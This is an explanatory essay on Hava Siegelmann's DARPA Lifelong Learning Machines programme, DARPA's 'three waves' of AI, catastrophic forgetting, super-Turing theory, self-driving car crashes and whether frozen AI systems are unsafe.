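# Hava Siegelmann on lifelong learning, robustness and the limits of AI that stops learning after training

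## Siegelmann's career and DARPA's three waves of AI

Hava Siegelmann is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) who works on neural networks, computer models loosely inspired by the brain. From 2016 to 2020 she ran research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the US Department of Defense that pays outside teams to attempt risky new technology. The best known is Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), announced in March 2017, which aimed to develop AI systems that keep learning while people use them. Siegelmann holds that AI without this ability is unsafe in a changing world. DARPA's leaders had a broader account of what AI lacked, which they presented as a history of three waves. Siegelmann's view partly follows that account and partly departs from it.

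Siegelmann studied in Israel, at the Technion and the Hebrew University, and earned a doctorate at Rutgers University in 1993 under Eduardo Sontag, according to WordDisk's *Hava Siegelmann*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Her thesis dealt with recurrent neural networks, in which signals loop back so that earlier inputs affect later outputs. This work led to her theory of "super-Turing" computation, which is beyond the reach of a machine with a fixed program, and to a 1998 book on the subject. At UMass she directed the Biologically Inspired Neural and Dynamical Systems (BINDS) Laboratory, and she co-invented support vector clustering, a method for sorting unlabelled data into groups. In 2016, DARPA's staff page gave July of that year as her starting date and listed lifelong learning, the theme of L2M, first among her interests.

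In a 2020 interview with Federal News Network, Siegelmann recalled starting in DARPA's hardware office and moving after about two years to the Information Innovation Office, which handles software. Besides L2M, she created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to defend machine learning against people who try to fool it. DARPA gave her its Meritorious Public Service Medal in 2020, and she returned to her laboratory and teaching. The interviewer said she had been on loan from the university for three years, but UMass counts four, which is closer to the time between July 2016 and mid-2020.

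### Training, deployment and forgetting

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers along links between simple units. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it carries a signal. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* explains how engineers set the weights of a network that recognises pets. They start with random values, show the network a labelled photo and compare its output with the label. An algorithm then works backwards through the links, changing each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats these steps with a large set of photos. Afterwards, the network can also tell dogs from cats in photos it wasn't trained on.

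An invented example with a single weight shows the principle. Suppose a program has to find enemies on a game screen and reports one wherever brightness times weight exceeds 1. Enemies have a brightness of 0.8 and the background has 0.4. If the weight starts at 0.5, the program misses every enemy, because 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4. Training raises the weight step by step. At 1.7, enemies score 1.36 and the background 0.68, so the program reports every enemy and nothing else.

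Deployment, which Siegelmann and DARPA call fielding, is the period when people put the system to real use. The weight of 1.7 now stays at 1.7 whatever happens, and Siegelmann calls a system in this condition "frozen". If somebody dims the screen by half, enemies have a brightness of 0.4 and score 0.68, so the program misses them all, though a human player would soon adjust. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the situations the system meets in use. Siegelmann gave the same kind of example in the Federal News Network interview, saying that AI does very well at computer games while the screen stays exactly the same, but may fail when the brightness changes.

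More training on the dim screen raises the weight to 3.4, and the program can again distinguish enemies (1.36) from background (0.68). But on the old, bright screen the background now scores 0.4 × 3.4, which is also 1.36, so the program reports enemies everywhere. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a real network, with millions of weights or more, the loss is often partial. Accuracy on task A might fall from 90% to 55% after training on task B (these figures are also only illustrative). If task A is a choice between two answers, 55% is little better than chance. A large network may well have room for both tasks, but nothing in the training on task B penalises new mistakes on task A, so the weights change to improve performance on task B alone.

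DARPA (2019) described the usual remedy as taking the system offline and retraining it on a dataset that includes the new information, "a long and arduous process". New information changes the system's weights and leaves the old examples on disk, so DARPA's statement in the same source that it overwrites the existing training set is imprecise.

### The three waves

Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, spoke of a "third wave" of AI on 2 May 2016, two months before Siegelmann arrived. In a talk at the Atlantic Council, which Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016) covered, she hoped for machines that could explain themselves, tell people their limitations, help to build causal models and apply what they had learned in one domain to another. Prabhakar set out the idea more fully in *Powerful But Limited*, an undated set of slides. The agenda for the National Academies' *Robotics and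 Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a one-day meeting in Washington, shows that she gave that talk on 12 December 2016, three months before DARPA announced L2M.

John Launchbury, who became director of the Information Innovation Office in September 2015, told the same history at greater length in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. Both judged each wave by four abilities. The table follows Launchbury's ratings.

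| Ability | First wave: rules written by hand | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation (a goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Poor | Strong | Perceives the world through a model of it |
| Learning | None | Strong, with very large training sets | Learns from a few examples; improves the model over time |
| Reasoning | Strong on narrow problems | Minimal | Uses the model to reason and decide |
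| Abstracting | None | None to speak of | Perhaps some |

Launchbury's example of the first wave is TurboTax, a program in which tax lawyers and accountants have turned the tax code into rules. It works through the facts of a particular case very well but can do almost nothing else. Prabhakar added that rule-based systems handle uncertainty badly, and DARPA had seen this in its own desert race for driverless cars. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, partly because the vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later five cars completed the course. Launchbury said the big change was that the teams had begun to use machine learning and to treat sensor data probabilistically.

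Launchbury wrote that the statistical systems that followed are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One of them captioned a picture of a baby with a toothbrush as a boy holding a baseball bat. Another recognised a panda in a picture, but labelled it a gibbon with 99% certainty after an engineer added a distortion that people cannot see. Such systems might also need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to learn handwriting, while a child needs one or two.

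Launchbury's last example, one of DARPA's standard illustrations of what was wrong with existing AI, was a system that failed because it was still learning after release. That is in tension with Siegelmann's programme, which sought AI that keeps learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn from conversation on Twitter, began to post offensive messages after users deliberately fed it offensive ones, and the company withdrew it within a day. Launchbury concluded that developers must be very cautious about the data that reach a system which is still learning.

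Launchbury wanted third-wave systems to have explanatory models. A second-wave system could justify labeling a picture a cat only by reporting that "cat" had the highest probability, whereas a third-wave system would point to the ears, paws and fur. A system with a model of how a hand moves across a page could learn a written numeral from very few samples. Prabhakar's slides also describe systems that "learn and reason as they encounter new tasks and situations", so learning during use was one of several elements in DARPA's definition of the third wave.

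The scheme is rough as history. In *Third Wave AI?* (2018), a reviewer at Conscious Entities objected that the first wave "smooshes together a messy history" of very different approaches. The waves also did not replace one another. Launchbury insisted that rule-based methods were still relevant and cited their recent success at finding security flaws in software. It is probably best to read the waves as a research agency's way of sorting its investments, with the third wave covering work it wanted to fund next.

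### The AI Next campaign

On 7 September 2018, Prabhakar's successor, Steven Walker, announced a campaign called AI Next. DARPA (2018) put it at more than $2 billion over several years, in "new and existing programs". Walker described it as a five-year plan of almost $2 billion that would include all of the agency's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. The figure was therefore DARPA's total planned AI spending, not a new fund. Over five years it comes to about $400 million a year, or about 12% of the $3.4 billion annual budget that the agency's deputy director, Highnam (2018), gave a month later in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

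DARPA's announcement listed four faults in second-wave systems: they depend on large amounts of good training data, do not adapt to changing conditions, offer limited guarantees of performance, and cannot explain their results to users. Walker added that their training would have to "cover every eventuality", which was costly and ultimately impossible. Siegelmann had made nearly the same point eighteen months earlier in *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), DARPA's announcement of L2M. She and the agency's leadership therefore agreed on the need for adaptation. The need for data and the lack of explanations were separate problems, and continual learning would not necessarily solve either.

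Much of AI Next had little to do with a third wave. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, told reporters in July 2019 that the campaign would also make second-wave methods more robust and apply them more widely, though he did not think they were ready to work on their own where safety was critical. Asymmetric Dialogue's *DARPA’s ‘AI Next’ Program Bearing Fruit* (2019) quotes him as saying, "We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet". Because of this uncertainty, DARPA was making small, fast awards of up to $1 million each to test ideas.

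### Siegelmann's version

Siegelmann gave UMass Amherst a short history of AI in 2020, when she received the medal. It begins as DARPA's does. The first generation was the medical expert systems of the 1980s, which imitated how a specialist approaches a task. The second was neural networks that learn from examples, which matured in the 1990s and outperformed the expert systems. In her account, current AI combines the two and works very well in fairly static environments, but it fails in conditions outside its training, and engineers must then withdraw it for lengthy retraining.

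Siegelmann sees the next step as a system that learns while it works, such as a car that drives more safely on ice each time it meets ice. She expected that within five years, by 2025, AI systems would mainly be L2M systems or contain L2M components. Her account does not include explanation, causal models or common sense, which are most of what Launchbury meant by a third wave.

In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Highnam (2019) put L2M first among DARPA's current programmes and described its aim as learning on the job "without catastrophic forgetting". But he also told the senators that the real breakthrough would have to wait until machines acquired common sense, the goal of another programme, Machine Common Sense.

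The disagreement is easy to miss because everyone involved used the word "adapt". Launchbury could count a system with fixed weights as a large step towards the third wave if it coped with unfamiliar tasks and gave sound reasons for its answers, but by Siegelmann's test it would still be frozen. Her main demand would be met by a network that improved with every mile it drove, even if it could not explain any of its decisions and so left Launchbury's cat question unanswered. DARPA had plenty of evidence that second-wave AI had serious limits, but that evidence does not by itself show that learning during deployment is the way to overcome them.

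### Did L2M inaugurate the third wave?

UMass Amherst's biography, *Hava Siegelmann*, states that L2M "inaugurated 'third-wave AI'". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Prabhakar was using the term, and speaking of DARPA's investments in third-wave AI, before Siegelmann joined the agency. Explainable AI, a programme to make machine-learning systems explain their outputs, already had a page on DARPA's website in October 2016, five months before the L2M announcement. That page does not mention a third wave, but a later version of DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2018, calls the programme "one of a handful" that the agency expected to enable third-wave systems.

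Prabhakar's slides date two earlier programmes to 2015. These were Big Mechanism, which had computers read research papers and assemble causal models from them, and Communicating with Computers. David Gunning, who managed Explainable AI, presented both alongside L2M and his own programme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, soon after a slide that defined third-wave technology by its explanatory models. But neither L2M's 2017 announcement nor DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) contains the words "third wave". Siegelmann spoke in them of a "new computing paradigm" and of "paradigm-changing approaches".

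The label also spread beyond L2M. GovCIO's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech* applied it to a project on connecting AI with the human nervous system and to SAIL-ON, a programme on AI that meets unexpected changes in its surroundings. Ted Senator of DARPA said a SAIL-ON system would have to recognise that the world had changed, work out how, adapt its response and update its model of the world. This is close to what Siegelmann was asking for.

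Siegelmann may well have influenced the inclusion of "continuous learning" among the five third-wave technologies on Prabhakar's slides of December 2016. She had been at DARPA for five months by then, with lifelong learning as a stated goal. L2M was, by her account, one of the agency's largest programmes. It brought funding and a community of researchers to learning during use, as part of a third wave that DARPA had already begun to fund.

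## Why Siegelmann holds that frozen AI is unsafe

The case for L2M was an argument that Siegelmann made in much the same form from 2017 to 2022. It has five steps.

1. No training set covers every situation. In DARPA's announcement of March 2017, Siegelmann called it "impossible for programmers to anticipate every problematic or surprising situation". In 2022 she wrote that frozen systems "are likely to fail" for this reason, in MBZUAI's *Intelligence Autonomy via Lifelong Learning AI* (2022), the abstract of a talk at a university in Abu Dhabi.
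2. A frozen system cannot learn from what it meets in use, so it repeats its errors. In *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, her slides for a DARPA summit in July 2018, Siegelmann wrote that after a change in the situation the machine "keeps making the same mistakes over and over".
3. Retraining is no way out. In 2017 Siegelmann said that taking a system out of service to train it on new data was "just not scalable".
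4. Greater autonomy makes the failures worse. The 2018 slides list this as a limitation of AI, and in 2020 Siegelmann told Federal News Network that the few partly self-driving cars then on the road already had accidents, so many such cars would have many more.
5. Safe use in changing conditions therefore requires learning during use. In the same 2020 interview she said that L2M was meant to solve "the safety issue that we have with AI today".

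It is hard to deny that the world contains more situations than any dataset. But the conclusion also assumes that a system will fail in situations missing from its training. Siegelmann does not argue for this assumption, which DARPA came close to asserting in its 2017 announcement, and it is too strong. The network that recognises pets, for instance, can also recognise them in new photos. How well a frozen system handles situations missing from its training is an empirical question, and the answer may be very different for a test car of 2018 and a language model of 2026.

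### Two crashes in March 2018

Siegelmann's main example is the self-driving car. Her 2018 slide on the limitations of AI almost certainly refers to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. One of the slide's picture credits names the Tempe Police Department, and one picture file, from March 2018, has "ubers" in its name. Police released videos of the crash that month, and it was thought to be the first in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2018).

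In its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car was approaching at 45 mph under the control of its software. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, according to KPBS (2019), it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely. Investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

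The car met a situation that its makers had left out, but it was a foreseeable one, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. Most of the NTSB's findings concern other failures. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and relied on a human operator to prevent a crash. The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact.

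A car that learned during use could not have learned from this collision in time to avoid it, because the first unmistakable sign of error was the impact itself. Siegelmann answered this kind of objection in 2020, saying that a learning car hardly ever reaches a point where it does not know what to do, because its earlier experience has led up to that point. She made the same claim more modestly to Osborn, in *The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is pursuing an unprecedented machine-learning “breakthrough”*: "If you learn all the time, you will not have as many surprises".

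The reply works well for ice, which is Siegelmann's own example. A car can meet a slightly slippery road before a very slippery one, and the software can measure from each small skid how badly it misjudged the grip. The reply works less well for the woman in Tempe. If a car mistakes a pedestrian for something else but drives past without touching anyone, it has no error to learn from unless a person reviews the recording. Gradual experience should make surprises rarer where mild versions come first and the system can register them as mistakes, but it offers little protection against a hazard that gives no warning.

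A Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in the same month is better evidence for Siegelmann's claim about repeated errors, because the car had made the same mistake before. Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, steered it into a highway barrier, killing the driver. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020), the car had steered toward the same spot four days earlier and several weeks earlier. Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature* reports that the driver had corrected it on earlier trips. The NTSB blamed both the system's limitations and the driver's distraction.

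Learning from those corrections might well have saved the driver's life, but it need not have involved changing any weights. A stored list of places where the driver had overruled Autopilot, with a rule to hand back control there, could have been enough. Tesla instead changed the software centrally. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* mentions an improved vision system and quicker alerts to drivers who take their hands off the wheel.

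### Retraining a whole fleet

When Siegelmann said that retraining does not scale, she had in mind a system that its owner must withdraw from service. A fleet operator can instead collect data from many cars, have engineers improve and test one program, and copy it to every car. The operator pays for the retraining once, so the cost per car falls as the fleet grows. Data from a near miss in one city can also improve cars in another, which would not happen if each car learned alone.

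The best evidence on how safe such a fleet can be comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
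|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo publishes its own confidence intervals as graphs. Those in the table are calculated from the crash counts that its figures imply (3, 183 and 80), treating the human rates as exact. The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were so few of them. Waymo produced the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government and that others can check. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in that version was in collisions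 between vehicles at intersections.

This is strong evidence against the claim that retraining cannot scale. Waymo tests each candidate software release against safety criteria before it goes on the road, and the crash record combines many releases. Because engineers kept replacing the software, the record provides little evidence of how safe a car would be if they had left it unchanged for years. Waymo's safety page does not describe how the company retrains its software, but approving each release would make little sense if the cars kept learning on their own between releases.

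The record does not cover Siegelmann's favourite example, because none of the cities in it has much snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. In unusual situations, the cars can contact a human agent for information. This is another way to handle surprises without learning in the car, but it requires a connection and an available person.

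As Siegelmann said, more self-driving cars will mean more crashes that involve them, but total injuries will fall if each car drives more safely than the person it replaces. Two other ways that autonomy can make failures worse are more worrying. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to step in, as a person could have in both crashes of March 2018. And if a fleet runs one program, every car has the same fault until engineers find it.

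Siegelmann's 2022 abstract is narrower in scope than the 2017 statement. It concerns satellites, robots and small medical devices, which must keep making safe decisions when communication is limited, power is short or the environment changes. A satellite out of contact cannot wait for the next software release or ask a human agent for help. The argument against relying on retraining is much stronger in such cases than for taxis in Phoenix.

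### Language models with fixed weights

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a more direct challenge to Siegelmann's conclusion. Developers train them on large amounts of text and then normally keep the weights fixed while people use them, yet they can do a very wide range of tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent advances gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had found such a proof before, so no training set could have contained it, which shows that a system does not have to fail when its training data doesn't cover a problem.

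A fixed program can adapt if it takes its current surroundings into account. Suppose the game program that fails when somebody dims the screen gets a new rule, to report an enemy wherever a spot is more than 1.5 times as bright as the background. On the bright screen, enemies have a brightness of 0.8 and the background 0.4, so the ratio is 2. On the dim screen, the values are 0.4 and 0.2, and the ratio is still 2. The program now works on both screens with the same threshold of 1.5, and it has nothing to forget when the screen brightens again.

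In-context learning works similarly on a far larger scale. A language model computes each word of its answer from its fixed weights and the text of the current session. If a user shows it three products and the codes a company uses for them, the model can often work out the code for a fourth. It does this by applying general procedures for finding and continuing patterns, which it learned in training, to the particular pattern in the session. The model loses what it picked up when the session ends.

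*LUDIUS* (2026) tested how models would behave as robots in everyday situations with people. The researchers told the models which norms to follow, then reversed the norms. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model passed under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed ones. The models were evidently following the instructions they were given, since habits from training could hardly have fitted both versions.

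Stored notes carry such adaptation from one session to the next. Software around the model saves text, such as a user's preference or an account of a failed attempt, and adds it to the model's input later, when it seems relevant. A model that once deleted the wrong file can record how that happened and avoid repeating the mistake a month later, even though its weights haven't changed.

In-context learning does not meet Siegelmann's demand as she stated it in the 2018 slides. She wanted machines that change their program, not just their output in response to input, and in-context learning changes only the output. But her complaint was that a system in use repeats its errors and gains nothing from its own experience, and a store of notes can remedy that when a person or the model itself can put the lesson into words. DARPA's 2017 announcement described a hypothetical car that would modify "its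 own programming and database", and a store of notes is a kind of database.

Notes are much less useful for skills that are hard to describe, such as judging the grip on an icy road. They also use up input space, which is limited, and they help only if the software finds the right one at the right moment. Siegelmann wanted a car that becomes more expert each time it drives on snow, and written notes alone seem unlikely to produce one.

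### Easy questions and repeated mistakes

A system can produce impressive results without being dependable. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 answers right if it answered all four variants four times each. On this measure, the same five models averaged about 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

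Some of this gap is what Siegelmann described. Across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, repeating the same mistake. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. The other half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Learning during use would not obviously fix these errors, because the existing weights can already produce the right answer.

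Vision was the weakest area, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning before an answer, which needs no new weights, did little to improve it. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. If the weights do not support good perception, longer reasoning will not make up for it. This supports Siegelmann's view, since the failure in Tempe was partly one of perception.

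The percentages do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers or staff who tried the original question in each family got 90.8% right, fewer than the best models on a single try. The models started each question afresh, without notes or feedback, so the study cannot show whether learning during use would close the gap. New releases did narrow it. Consistency rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for version 5.2.

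Unreliability matters most in long tasks, where small errors add up. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a 30-step task without error only about 55% of the time. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which reliable completion fell sharply as tasks grew longer and the consistency of AI agents improved more slowly than their accuracy. Siegelmann has good reason to say that frozen systems still fail in ways that make them risky to leave unsupervised, but it is much less clear that changing their weights during use would fix this.

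### The 2020 forecast

Siegelmann forecast that by 2025 AI would mainly be L2M systems or contain L2M components. She based this on early adoption, telling UMass Amherst that real-world systems were already beginning to incorporate some L2M improvements. If an L2M system is one whose weights change as it works, then judging by the leading language models, AI was not mainly L2M systems by 2025, or by late 2026. Developers improve these models by releasing new versions, and they do so quickly. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested for their November 2026 paper, 16 had come out since late July.

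New version numbers do not prove that the weights stay fixed between releases, because a company could make small updates under the same name, or keep separate weights for each customer, without outsiders noticing. Neither Kelly and colleagues nor Waymo report any updating of weights during use, but neither set out to look for it. It therefore remains unclear whether any widely used model updated its weights during use in 2026.

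The forecast about "components" is harder to judge, because Siegelmann did not define the term. It came true if in-context learning and stored notes count, although neither changes the model's weights. If a component has to change the weights during use, there is no good evidence that the forecast came true. Siegelmann had also warned in 2020 that "it is very hard for a machine to learn actively", while reporting a huge amount of progress in L2M.

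## Learning during use: the theory, the L2M programme and its results

Siegelmann's case for L2M draws on a theory of computation that she began to develop more than twenty years earlier. In her 2018 slides, she says that a Turing machine changes its output in response to input, while a super-Turing machine changes its program. Her theorems do not show that learning during use gives a machine powers that no fixed program could have. The extra power comes from an assumption that no L2M system meets, so the theorems do not support her conclusion.

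### Rational and real weights

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a person calculating by rote. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. With enough time and tape, it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. It cannot solve some problems, most famously the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

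In the 1990s Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag compared recurrent networks with this model. *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2014) restates the two main theorems. Networks whose weights are all rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) can decide exactly the same questions as Turing machines. Such a network can hold the whole tape in the value of a single unit. For instance, it can store the symbols 3, 5 and 7 as 3/8 + 5/64 + 7/512, and add or remove the first symbol with simple arithmetic.

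If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can do more. A real number can have infinitely many digits that follow no rule, so it can store an infinite list of answers. Suppose someone numbers every pair of program and input, and sets the nth digit of a weight to 1 if the program in the nth pair stops on its input and to 0 if it doesn't. A network with this weight could solve the halting problem by looking up the right digit.

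In general, such a network can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time whatever a Turing machine can solve with "advice", a string of extra information that depends only on the length of the input. Computer scientists call this class of problems P/poly. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) discusses a hierarchy that lies between the two theorems. A weight adds no power if a short program can quickly produce its digits, and adds the most if its first n digits take about n bits to describe.

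Nobody could write down the weight that solves the halting problem, because a program that generated its digits would solve the problem. Reading the weight from a physical device also looks hopeless. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes work by Beggs and colleagues on idealised measurements, in which the time needed grew exponentially with the number of digits. According to Cabessa and Siegelmann, even an arbitrarily small amount of analogue noise reduces these networks to the level of finite automata, which are weaker than Turing machines.

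### Networks whose weights change

Siegelmann later looked for the same computational power without infinitely precise weights. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2011), in *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks are Super-Turing*, proved that rational weights are enough if they change over time. Their 2014 paper showed that even switching weights between two values, such as 0 and 1, is enough. This seems to suggest that a network that learns can compute more than any computer can.

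But an ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites itself. The processor follows fixed rules and treats the program as data, so a Turing machine can imitate the whole process. In the game program described earlier, training raised the weight from 1.7 to 3.4, but the training was itself a program, and one Turing machine could run both.

Cabessa and Siegelmann accept this point. They write that the network stays at Turing's level if a computable procedure drives the changes, so the extra power needs changes that no program could generate. In their proof, one weight takes a series of values that encode the advice for inputs of length 1, length 2 and so on, and the rest of the network waits for the value it needs. The changing weight supplies answers from outside, much as the infinitely long weight did.

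The weights in this proof also change on a schedule, whatever input the network receives. Learning normally means changes that depend on the input, which the 2011 paper left for future work. Cabessa (2019), in *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, showed that a network whose weights change by a rule modelled on biological synapses can simulate any Turing machine, but did not show that it can do more.

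In 2014 Cabessa and Siegelmann argued that nature might supply non-computable changes, for example through quantum randomness. That is possible, but to solve the halting problem the changes would have to encode the correct answers, which randomness alone does not provide.

Siegelmann claims in her slides that replacing a fixed program with lifelong learning leads to super-Turing computation. By the definition used in the theorems, this is wrong unless the learning follows a non-computable pattern. *Super-Turing synaptic resistor circuits for intelligent morphing wing* uses the term more loosely, for the brain's ability to learn and make inferences at the same time. A lifelong learner may well be super-Turing in this sense, but that doesn't mean it can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

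The theorem on rational weights requires units whose precision grows with the length of the tape. In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Chung and Siegelmann studied a more realistic network, with fixed precision and two memory stacks that grow when needed. They proved that a network of 54 units with these stacks can simulate any Turing machine. Without growing memory, a fixed-precision network can simulate only a Turing machine with a limited tape, which is also true of any real computer. The paper leaves open how to train the network, and the usual training method cannot train the stacks directly.

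None of this makes learning during use less valuable. On an icy road, a car that stopped learning after training lacks information about the ice, and an ordinary program can use that information once it arrives. Experiments have to measure how much a system gains by learning from it.

### What L2M set out to build

DARPA divided L2M into two technical areas. One developed complete learning systems and their components, and the other studied how living things learn, to turn those mechanisms into algorithms. When DARPA announced the teams in May 2018, the University of California, Irvine planned to study how two brain regions, the hippocampus and the cortex, share the work of memory. Tufts University was studying regeneration in animals such as salamanders to build robots that change their structure. A Columbia University team had already trained a network to reproduce itself, which is difficult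 because the target shifts each time the network learns.

Siegelmann listed five core capabilities of an L2M system in the 2018 slides:

1. Continual learning: the system learns while it runs, from data that do not arrive as a steady, well-mixed sample.
2. Adaptation: it applies old skills to new tasks and circumstances without forgetting them.
3. Goal-driven perception: it selects its input according to its mission.
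4. Selective plasticity: it balances stability against change and knows when to learn.
5. Safety and monitoring: its behaviour stays correct although the system keeps changing.

Siegelmann's examples, the car that improves on snow and a plane that learns to fly more efficiently and safely, were goals. She told Federal News Network that L2M was building core technology and that applications such as financial prediction and medical testing would follow.

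### How replay works

Replay, one of the main remedies for catastrophic forgetting, mixes old or regenerated examples into new training. To see how replay works, suppose the game program also measures the screen's overall light level, which is 1 on the bright screen and 0.5 on the dim one. It multiplies a spot's brightness by a weight w, subtracts the light level times a second weight v, and reports an enemy if the result exceeds 1.

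Training on the dim screen alone might again end at w = 3.4, with v = 0, and cause the same forgetting as before. But unlike the program with one weight, this one has settings that work on both screens, such as w = 5 and v = 1.5:

| | Enemy | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Bright screen | 5 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Dim screen | 5 × 0.4 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 5 × 0.2 − 0.75 = 0.25 |

Replay gives the program a reason to look for these settings, in three steps. The system first produces examples of the old task, either from storage or from a generator, a network trained to imitate them. It then labels each one with the answer that its earlier version would have given. Finally, it trains on old and new examples together and tries to reduce a combined loss, or measure of error. A common choice, where N is the number of tasks so far, is:

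total loss = (1/N) × loss on the new task + (1 − 1/N) × loss on the replayed tasks

With two tasks, each counts for half of the loss. At w = 3.4 and v = 0, the program gets all the dim spots right but half of the bright ones (the background) wrong. If the loss is the share of mistakes, the total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so training continues until it finds settings that suit both screens. Real systems use a smoother measure of error, but the principle is the same. Replay cannot help if no such settings exist, as with the single weight.

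In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020), van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias took the idea of replay from the brain, which reactivates patterns of activity that represent memories. Replaying examples produced by a generator already worked on toy problems, even when a network learned a few classes of object at a time and later had to tell all of them apart. Scaling this up was harder, partly because the generator has to produce convincing complex images. Their version regenerates the network's internal activity instead, so it doesn't need to store or recreate the old images. L2M researchers later used a similar method in a system that plays StarCraft II, with mixed results.

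### How evaluators measured the systems

Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, evaluated five L2M systems, each in a different simulated world. They used five measures:

- Retention compares later scores on a task with the score when the system first learned it. Zero means no change, and a negative number means forgetting.
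- Forward transfer is the score on a task not yet learned after the system learns another task, divided by the score before.
- Backward transfer is the same ratio for a task that the system already knows.
- Relative performance compares the system with a single-task expert, a similar system that trains on one task only.
- Sample efficiency compares how quickly the two improve with experience.

The threshold for the last four is 1. If accuracy on task A falls from 90% to 55% after training on task B, as in the earlier example, backward transfer is 55/90, or 0.61, and retention is −35. The thresholds are strict because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, they amount to perfect memory and perfect transfer.

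The table gives average results for one main version of each system.

| Team and task | Retention | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania: finding objects in homes | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne: recognising vehicles and traffic equipment from a drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
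| HRL Laboratories: driving | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne National Laboratory: exploring an open world | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI International: playing StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

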